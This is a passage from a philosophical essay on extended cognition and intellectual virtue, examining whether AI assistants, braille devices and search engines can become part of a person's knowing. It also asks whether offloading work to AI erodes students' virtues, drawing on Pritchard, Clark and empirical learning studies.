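Temp2 is an unfortunate example, because on the other six days the room still changes to fit the thermometer, and her beliefs are true for the same wrong reason as Temp's. A thermometer that sticks in damp weather would have been a better example for Clark. Naeem objects more generally, in *Is a subpersonal virtue epistemology possible?* (2023), that precision estimation is more widespread than epistemic responsibility, so it cannot be a form of it. Alvin's brain, for example, could well give a high weight to the correct sums that his lesion produces, and by Clark's standard he would then know the answers. Clark could accept this, since he describes his view as a sophisticated kind of reliabilism, but Pritchard could not. Pritchard would do better to say that precision estimation helps people to notice when something is wrong, and to require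 that Otto himself respond when the notebook misleads him.

### Max and his braille devices

Pritchard, English and Ravenscroft (2021), in *Extended cognition, assistive technology and education*, looked for a more convincing case of extended cognition than Otto, whose notebook they now consider a mere instrument, and found it in special needs education. They rely mostly on argument. Designers of assistive technology want people to use it fluently and without thinking about it, which integration also requires. Children who learn to use a communication device this way are therefore plausible examples of extended cognition. They also hypothesize that learners reach this point through "productive struggle", meaning difficulties that make them think without making them give up.

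The observations come from a single group interview in May 2018 with five teachers at a British school for children with vision impairments. The teachers described a blind boy with some hearing loss, whom the paper calls Max. The manufacturer was ending support for his braille device, so the school introduced him to a new one, the BrailleNote Touch. He lost work on it and stopped trusting it, and he did not regain that trust even after a specialist trainer dealt with nearly all his concerns. He then tried a third device, the Brailliant. He transferred many commands from his first device and discovered features that his teacher did not know. When the teacher typed, the words appeared in braille, so they could tease each other about chess.

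Pritchard and colleagues conclude that the BrailleNote Touch remained an instrument, whereas the Brailliant started to become an extension of Max himself. Their interview with his teachers is good evidence that he used the Brailliant more fluently and was happier with it. It is weak evidence about integration, because the researchers did not speak to Max and report no test of what he did when the Brailliant misled him. The clearest example of Max noticing and responding to errors involves the BrailleNote Touch, not the Brailliant.

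Max's story is also relevant to the 2018 claim about endorsement. He compared the devices, chose one and kept working out how to do more with it. Pritchard and colleagues say that a device can still confuse its user and provoke critical reflection after it has become part of his thinking. This fits the view that people can endorse a device when they adopt it and later use it fluently, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that a device endorsed for reasons always remains an instrument.

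If the paper is right, a school that keeps such a device over the holidays deprives the pupil of part of his cognitive character. Testing him without it would also be hard to justify.

### Should AI tools make themselves noticed?

Fluent use looks less attractive when the device makes strange mistakes. Neural networks can misclassify a picture of a car after alterations that would not fool a person. Wheeler worried that people who use such systems without noticing them will adopt the systems' errors. He recommended designing the systems to keep users aware of them, although he later looked for a balance between tools that go unnoticed and tools that intrude.

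In *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, Naeem and Hauser (2024) think this concedes too much. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind user. After a year, Saira no longer notices the voice and is simply aware of a door ahead. Amna has an early version that stays silent about doors. She keeps walking into them, so she cannot stop paying attention to the device. Naeem and Hauser infer that people are unlikely to use very unreliable tools fluently. Amna might also learn to rely on EarSpeak when it speaks and ignore its silences, which would give her a reliable process based on a partly unreliable device.

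They add that someone who uses a technology fluently can still inspect it. Saira, a computer engineer, can study EarSpeak's code. Errors can also interrupt fluent use. If EarSpeak stays silent when Saira stands in front of her own kitchen table, she will notice that something is wrong, just as someone who glimpses a lion on a dark city street will distrust her eyes.

Naeem and Hauser call this alertness *epistemic* integration. They distinguish it from *metaphysical* integration, which makes a device part of someone's thinking whether or not she would notice its failures. Palermos had treated the two as having the same conditions. Saira could achieve epistemic integration by learning what makes EarSpeak reliable, then practising until she uses it fluently. Others could achieve it through long use alone. Both routes are harder with AI. Even a neural network's developers may not know why it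 is reliable, and a person who relies on long use has little protection while she is still learning to notice its failures.

Their recommendations are meant to speed this up:

- AI tools should indicate how confident they are, and should fail conspicuously instead of offering a best guess.
- Experts should be the ones to use expert systems. A cardiologist will know better than to cut an important vein because an AI suggests it.
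- Companies should disclose how they trained their systems, and the public should learn more about how AI works and fails.

General-purpose chatbots are the difficult case. Naeem and Hauser imagine Faiza, who asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy. She knows that the deep sea is dark, so she would reject the answer that they live on sunlight, but she would not notice if the chatbot wrongly said that they eat certain rocks. For AI systems that make many subtle errors, Naeem and Hauser recommend a design that keeps the user aware of the system. This concedes much of Wheeler's point where it matters most. Greater reliability does not entirely solve the problem either. An EarSpeak that misses one table in a hundred does less harm than one that misses them all, but it gives Saira fewer opportunities to learn when it fails.

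Buijsman and colleagues (2025) make similar design proposals, though not in reply to Naeem and Hauser. To preserve people's ability to monitor their own thinking, they suggest training, making failures easier to see, and adding "positive friction" to AI tools.

### One assistant, three verdicts

The following example is invented for this report. Lena, a chemistry student, has used the same AI assistant for a year. She once asked it about patent law, which she has never studied. She first tried it on a hundred chemistry problems from a textbook with printed answers, and now regularly discusses chemistry problems with it. She also uses it to search her laboratory notes, which she writes herself and consults many times a day.

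| | Patent law | Chemistry problems | Her own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the process reliable? | Yes, though she has not checked | Yes: 96 of 100 correct | Yes: it nearly always finds the right entry |
| Does she know why? | No | No, she knows only its record | Broadly: she wrote the entries carefully and it shows her the originals |
| Is there two-way feedback? | Hardly: one question and one answer | Yes, over many exchanges | Yes, throughout the day |
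| Does she respond to conflicts? | Only if the answer is absurd | Yes, if the error is large | Yes, in most cases |
| Most plausible verdict | Informant | Instrument | Part of her ability |

In the patent case, Lena resembles Jenny, who asks a stranger for directions. Lena chooses a sensible source and would reject a ridiculous answer, but the assistant deserves most of the credit. Her contribution is enough for the weak credit condition as Pritchard explained it in 2010. In 2021, however, Pritchard and colleagues explained "significant" credit as meaning that the success is *more* attributable to the person's agency than to other factors. Neither Jenny nor Lena would meet that standard, which is hard to distinguish from the strong condition that Pritchard rejected. Lena's belief must also be safe. If a slightly different wording of her question could easily have produced a false answer,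 she does not know, even though the answer she got was right.

With the chemistry problems, two-way feedback does not settle whether the assistant is part of Lena's cognitive abilities. Her questions and its answers depend on each other, but the same is true in a conversation with a human tutor. The exchange is also unlike Palermos's telescope, since the chat log divides it neatly into inputs and outputs. The assistant is an instrument here because Lena accepts its answers on the basis of its score on the textbook problems.

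She does respond to some conflicts. If the assistant tells her that dissolving sodium hydroxide in water absorbs heat, she will remember the flask warming in her hand and look it up. If it gives a value for the heat released that is five per cent too high, she won't know enough to notice. Fluency alone would therefore not make the assistant part of her ability to solve such problems; she would also have to learn enough chemistry to catch more of its errors. Even then, integration would not excuse her if she put the wrong value in a research report. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that people who hand over research work to an AI enhancement remain just as responsible for mistakes in the finished work, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with the designers.

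Lena's notes are the best candidate for extended knowledge. She does not know in detail how the search works, but she does not need to, just as Otto does not need to know the chemistry of ink. She uses the search without deliberating, what it finds shapes her next experiment, and she usually recognises an entry that does not belong. If she started checking every result before accepting it, the assistant would go back to being an instrument. It comes closest to being part of her cognitive ability when it returns what she has learned and written down, because she is then best able to notice its mistakes.

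## Why intellectual virtues cannot be handed to a device, and what follows for AI

To catch her assistant's mistakes, Lena has to know chemistry, but she also has to care whether the assistant is right and be willing to check even when checking is tedious. This conscientiousness is part of her character, and it is an intellectual virtue. Pritchard argues that a device can become part of a person's cognitive ability but never part of an intellectual virtue.

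### Watson's eyesight and Holmes's eye for detail

Pritchard (2018), in *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, uses Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson to explain the difference between an ability and a virtue. Both men look round a room where somebody has died and see the victim, the open window and the revolver on the mantelpiece, but only Holmes realises that somebody has faked the scene. Watson has good eyesight, which is an ability, while Holmes is observant, which Pritchard counts as a virtue.

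| | An ability, such as eyesight | A virtue, such as being observant |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Often innate, or picked up without reflection | Needs reflection and practice, and fades without them |
| Motive | None required | A desire for the truth |
| Breadth | Usually one kind of task | Many kinds of inquiry |
| Role | Supplies information, often passively | Directs the person's abilities |
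| Value | Depends on how useful it is | Part of a good life, and valuable for its own sake |
| Possible excess? | No: sharper sight is always better | Yes: a person can obsess over trivial details |

Intellectual virtues differ from cognitive abilities mainly in motive and role. A lawyer who builds a brilliant case without caring whether the defendant is guilty shows great ability but no virtue. A conscientious scientist checks her data a second time because she wants to get it right, and she uses her eyesight and arithmetic to do so. How a trait is acquired is a less reliable way to tell the two apart. Learning to read X-rays takes years of deliberate practice, and the skill fades without use, but it is still an ability by Pritchard's other criteria.

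### The device that questions hasty judgements

Pritchard imagines a woman who carries a device that detects when she is reacting automatically and makes her think about the grounds for her judgement, which may lead her to change her mind. Over time she uses the device as fluently as other people use their own habit of stopping to think. Pritchard accepts that it could by then be part of an extended ability. But she does not yet have a virtue, because a habit of thought can exist without any desire for the truth, and she may only want to avoid looking foolish in meetings.

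Now suppose that she comes to care about the truth, considers what the device does for her, and endorses it for that reason. Pritchard thinks that she can now have the virtue, but that she now uses the device because she has satisfied herself that it serves her purposes. That makes it an instrument, and her success is due almost entirely to her unextended character. The device is therefore never part of a virtue, since she has no virtue before she endorses it and uses it as an instrument afterwards.

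Pritchard compares the device to a parent who keeps questioning a child's hasty conclusions until the child becomes conscientious in her own right. But the parent eventually stops, whereas the woman still carries the device. If she jumps to conclusions on a day when she leaves it at home, it is hard to believe that her usual carefulness was almost entirely her own.

It is also doubtful that reflectively endorsing a device makes it an instrument. Like Otto with his notebook, the woman could endorse her device once and then use it without going back over her reasons. Her carefulness could still express a virtue, as the scientist's habitual checking does. People also reflectively endorse techniques that are wholly in their heads. Someone who knows that she is hasty may silently count to ten before answering because this helps her get things right, and her counting is still part of her thinking.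 So the device would need some further feature, beyond being endorsed, to count as an external tool.

Pritchard's own Holmes example is also a problem for the idea that technology is an instrument if a virtue guides its use. He allows that implanted technology could extend a person's eyesight, and says that Holmes would use such eyesight under the guidance of his virtue. But Holmes's virtue guides his natural eyesight too, so his natural eyes would also count as instruments.

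Pritchard's second argument is that the intellectual virtues manage everything else in a person's thinking, including any extended abilities, and so are by nature unextended. Turner (2022), in *Neuromedia, cognitive offloading, and intellectual perseverance*, reports Carter's related point that people cannot hand over cognitive work "all the way down", because somebody has to manage the devices. This shows that the person must do some of the managing, but not that she does it without devices. A firm needs a manager, for example, but the manager can still use a diary.

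The argument does establish the weaker claim that nobody can acquire a virtue just by having a device fitted, because the device cannot supply the desire for truth or do the endorsing. Turner contrasts glasses, which give a person good eyesight at once, with a school, which can only give her opportunities to develop good character. So a device cannot be conscientious on someone's behalf, but it might still be one of the means by which a conscientious person is conscientious. Pritchard comes close to allowing this in *Extended cognition and humility*, where he sees no barrier in principle to extended processes helping people develop and manifest humility, although he thinks there may be limits.

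### Can a careful user have an extended mind?

In *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind*, Schwengerer (2020) finds a similar conflict in the use of search engines. He imagines Gotto, a museum worker with a poor memory, who looks up historical events on his phone during conversations and believes the first result. Gotto meets Clark's conditions for an extended mind, which include accepting information more or less automatically. But a virtuous user knows that advertisers try to push their pages up the rankings, so he compares several results before believing any of them. Because he doesn't accept results automatically, it seems that the search engine can't count as part of his mind.

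Schwengerer argues that even if the Web really works as Gotto's memory, a careful person in his position would scrutinise it more than other people scrutinise theirs, because it can go wrong more easily. Anyone can write a false restaurant address in Otto's notebook in a few seconds, whereas planting a false belief in a brain takes work.

To solve this, Schwengerer treats integration as a matter of degree. He adopts Richard Heersmink's list of eight dimensions, which include how often a person uses a device, how much she trusts it, how fluently she uses it and how closely it is tailored to her. A more careful museum worker, Sgotto, compares results and picks the most promising. He scores low on trust and fluency but may score high on other dimensions, so the Web is still integrated into his thinking to some extent.

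This gives up too much for Pritchard's purposes, because fluency helps distinguish an ability from a tool. If a man has weighed himself on the same bathroom scales every morning for twenty years, his use of them rates highly on frequency and permanence, but the scales are not part of his mind.

In *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, Smart and Clowes (2021) also doubt that high scores on other dimensions can make up for low trust. Personalised search results may reinforce a user's biases, and people tend to mistake information that is easy to take in for information that is true. High scores for personalisation and fluency can therefore make someone a worse knower.

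They propose that a person exercises virtue earlier. A careful person finds out which systems deserve trust, and for what, and then accepts their answers automatically, just as she stops checking what a friend tells her once she knows the friend is honest. Her virtue helps her build the extended ability but is not part of how that ability operates. On this proposal, as on Pritchard's view, the virtue itself is not extended.

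The friend comparison works less well for systems that change. Michael Lynch reported in 2016 that when he asked Google what had happened to the dinosaurs, it returned a creationist page. Smart and Clowes asked the same question in 2020 and got an account of the extinction 65.5 million years ago. Google had apparently improved, but it could also have got worse, and a user who had stopped checking might not have noticed. Smart and Clowes accept that users should be cautious with a system whose reliability varies. The user will therefore need to exercise her intellectual virtues again from time to time.

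### A pupil who can look up everything

Pritchard's main conclusions are about education. He imagines a child whose wearable device gives her reliable facts so smoothly that it works as part of her memory. She knows far more than any earlier pupil, but she never questions what she receives or uses it to find anything out. Pritchard thinks a school system that produced such a child would be seriously deficient, so the purpose of education cannot be just to fill pupils with facts.

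It is less clear that the child knows all these things. Unreflective integration requires a person to respond when a device conflicts with her other faculties. If the child would accept that Paris is in Italy an hour after learning that it is in France, the device is not properly integrated, and she does not yet know the facts it gives her. If she would object, she has already begun to question what the device gives her. Pritchard can still say that she has too little curiosity, which is enough for his point about schools.

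In the neuromedia paper, Pritchard considers a technology that is harder to notice. Neuromedia, a term associated with Lynch, refers to technology that would put information directly into a person's thinking. If a user wondered how many moons Saturn has, the answer would come to mind as though she remembered it, and she might not know that she had used a device. Pritchard considers this a much more convincing case of extended cognition than Otto's notebook. He expects that it would remove much of the reason for memorising facts and even for learning foreign languages, leaving schools with what he regards as their main task, developing intellectual character. That task would also become more urgent, because neuromedia could misinform people as easily as inform them, and a prudent user would make sure she could manage without it if it failed.

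Pritchard thinks that technology can help with this task. He describes a project in two Scottish prisons, Low Moss and Cornton Vale, which combined an offline version of an online philosophy course with group discussions. He reports that over a couple of months the prisoners became better at explaining their reasoning, following other people's arguments and persisting with hard problems. He claims only that this brought them closer to being virtuous. He does not separate the effect of the course from that of the discussions, so his account is better evidence for the programme as a whole than for the technology.

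Pritchard also sketches an app for pupils, based on what he jokingly calls a "Schmoogle search". Pupils would start from a question and follow it with others, and teachers would grade how interesting the inquiry was. Once the app had enough grades, it could show a pupil what good inquirers had asked next. As he says, this would train skills that the virtues require. But a pupil who followed the suggestions only to raise her score would have those skills but lack curiosity.

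### Pritchard on AI

Pritchard uses this distinction in all his statements about AI, but he is more worried in some than in others. In the abstract of a talk for a workshop at UC Irvine, he says that fears about large language models in education are overstated. Pupils may no longer need some of the skills that AI can take over, but they cannot hand over their intellectual character, and AI may remind teachers that developing this character was always the purpose of education.

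His abstracts for two talks in April 2026 are more pessimistic. *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education* predicts that AI will become a seamless part of students' thinking, as natural to use as their own memory, and that they will therefore be less inclined to develop their memory and reasoning. The other abstract, in Temple University's *Pacific APA Virtual Symposium Watch Party*, argues that classroom technology is normally compatible with extended cognition but that AI is not, because it undermines students' "executive cognitive agency", their ability to direct their own thinking.

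Taken literally, these abstracts conflict. According to the first, the trouble is that AI *will* extend students' minds. According to the second, it is that AI, unlike other technology, doesn't fit extended cognition. Pritchard's interview with his colleague Aaron James suggests how to reconcile them. He says people make themselves smarter with technology by using high-level abilities, including the virtues, to direct how they hand over lower-level ones. A student who asks an AI to find articles for an argument she is developing still directs the work. If the AI also chooses the question, constructs the argument and decides when the essay is finished, she does very little thinking for it to extend.

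Pritchard's paper "Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will" is about AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. This account of its argument comes from the interview, where Pritchard says that writing an essay matters because of the reading, reasoning and arguing that go into it, and that students' virtues will degrade over time if they skip these.

Students can hand AI the task of planning an essay, but not the trait they would have developed by planning it themselves. This distinction presumably resolves the apparent contradiction between AI doing high-level work and nobody being able to offload high-level abilities.

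Pritchard's remedies include "cloistered" periods of teaching without AI and explaining to students why character matters. He also directs a project at UC Irvine that teaches four "Anteater Virtues", named after the university's mascot: curiosity, integrity, intellectual humility and intellectual tenacity.

Pritchard was more optimistic earlier. *ChatGPT and the Technology‑Education Tension* (Cassinadri, 2024) reports that in 2014 and 2016 he used extended cognition to reconcile technology with the education of character. One reason he gave at the time, quoted by Turner, was that the exercise of intellectual virtue is "not incidental to cognitive integration, but rather a key element". If that were right, students could not integrate a device without using some virtue. By 2018 Pritchard held that integration could be completely unreflective, which removes this safeguard and allows for the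 child who knows everything without ever asking a question.

### Does handing over the work weaken the virtues?

The claim that nobody can offload a virtue is conceptual and rests on what a virtue is. It does not support the prediction that offloading *erodes* people's virtues. Nobody can offload physical fitness either, but whether owning a car makes someone unfit depends on how much she still walks.

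The first of the April abstracts supports the prediction by citing *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing short essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group, and after the first session most of that group could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided could use it. According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*, memory-related brain waves seemed weaker in the former ChatGPT users.

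This is weak evidence of lasting harm. Eighteen people is a very small sample, and the two groups were doing different tasks when the researchers compared them, because only one had ChatGPT. Weaker brain activity during a task also does not necessarily mean a weaker ability. Kosmyna herself objected to headlines saying that ChatGPT makes people dumber, because the study had not found that.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues provide better evidence in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), which reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without it. In a later exam without AI, they did 17 per cent worse than the students who had practised without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided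 this loss. The experiment shows that AI can prevent people from learning a skill, and that this depends heavily on how the AI is designed.

Neither study measured a virtue. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, which people learn in order to accomplish tasks, from basic cognitive abilities. The Turkish students failed to learn some mathematical skills, but this does not show that their memory or attention got worse, let alone that they cared less about the truth. To test Pritchard's prediction, researchers would have to follow students for years and find out whether heavy users of AI become less willing to check a claim or persist with a problem when nobody is making them.

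Turner argues that they probably would. Virtues need sustained mental activity, and a person who offloads too much, too often and across too many tasks becomes passive. He illustrates this with John, who has a paper to write and starts daydreaming whenever it gets difficult. Neuromedia that found his sources and drafted his outline would help him finish. It would make him more efficient but not more persevering, because perseverance means overcoming obstacles and the device would have removed them.

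Turner also acknowledges that if John offloads only the dull parts and keeps the demanding ones, he can persevere with goals he values more. This seems right, though which parts are dull depends on who is writing. An experienced historian loses little by letting a machine outline a routine report, but a first-year student who has never made an outline may be handing over the part she would have learned most from.

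A related worry, raised by critics including Leon Kass and Michael Sandel, is that enhanced successes are trivial because the enhancement has removed the obstacles. Carter and Pritchard reply to these critics in *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement* (2019), where they propose that enhancement should aim at cognitive achievement and not merely at more knowledge. They also argue that their proposal fits well with extended cognition. If a device is part of someone's ability, a success that depends on it can still be hers. But Turner reports that Carter elsewhere takes achievements to require difficulty and effort. By that standard, recalling the number of Saturn's moons with neuromedia is no achievement, however well integrated the device, though using it to work out why Saturn has so many could be one.

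Clark is more hopeful. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that people have always built thinking systems that include outside resources, and that fears of new tools making them stupid are as old as Plato's worries about writing. He cites research on the board game Go, in which human players made more novel moves after AI systems surpassed them. The players could learn from the AI's games but still had to choose their own moves, so this is evidence for studying with AI, not for letting it do the work. Clark also wants people to use AI critically, and calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which Tom Chatfield, in Social Science Space (2025), explains as deciding what you do and don't want to outsource. This is very close to the directing role Pritchard gives the virtues. Clark and Pritchard differ mainly over whether the person doing the directing is partly made up of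 her tools.

*The calculator analogy* (2026) argues that students need patience, vigilance and humility to learn with language models, and that developers should encourage these traits by building in prompts and reflective questions. An assistant built this way would be a working version of Pritchard's device for questioning hasty judgements. It could give a student practice in being careful, if she answers the questions instead of clicking past them.
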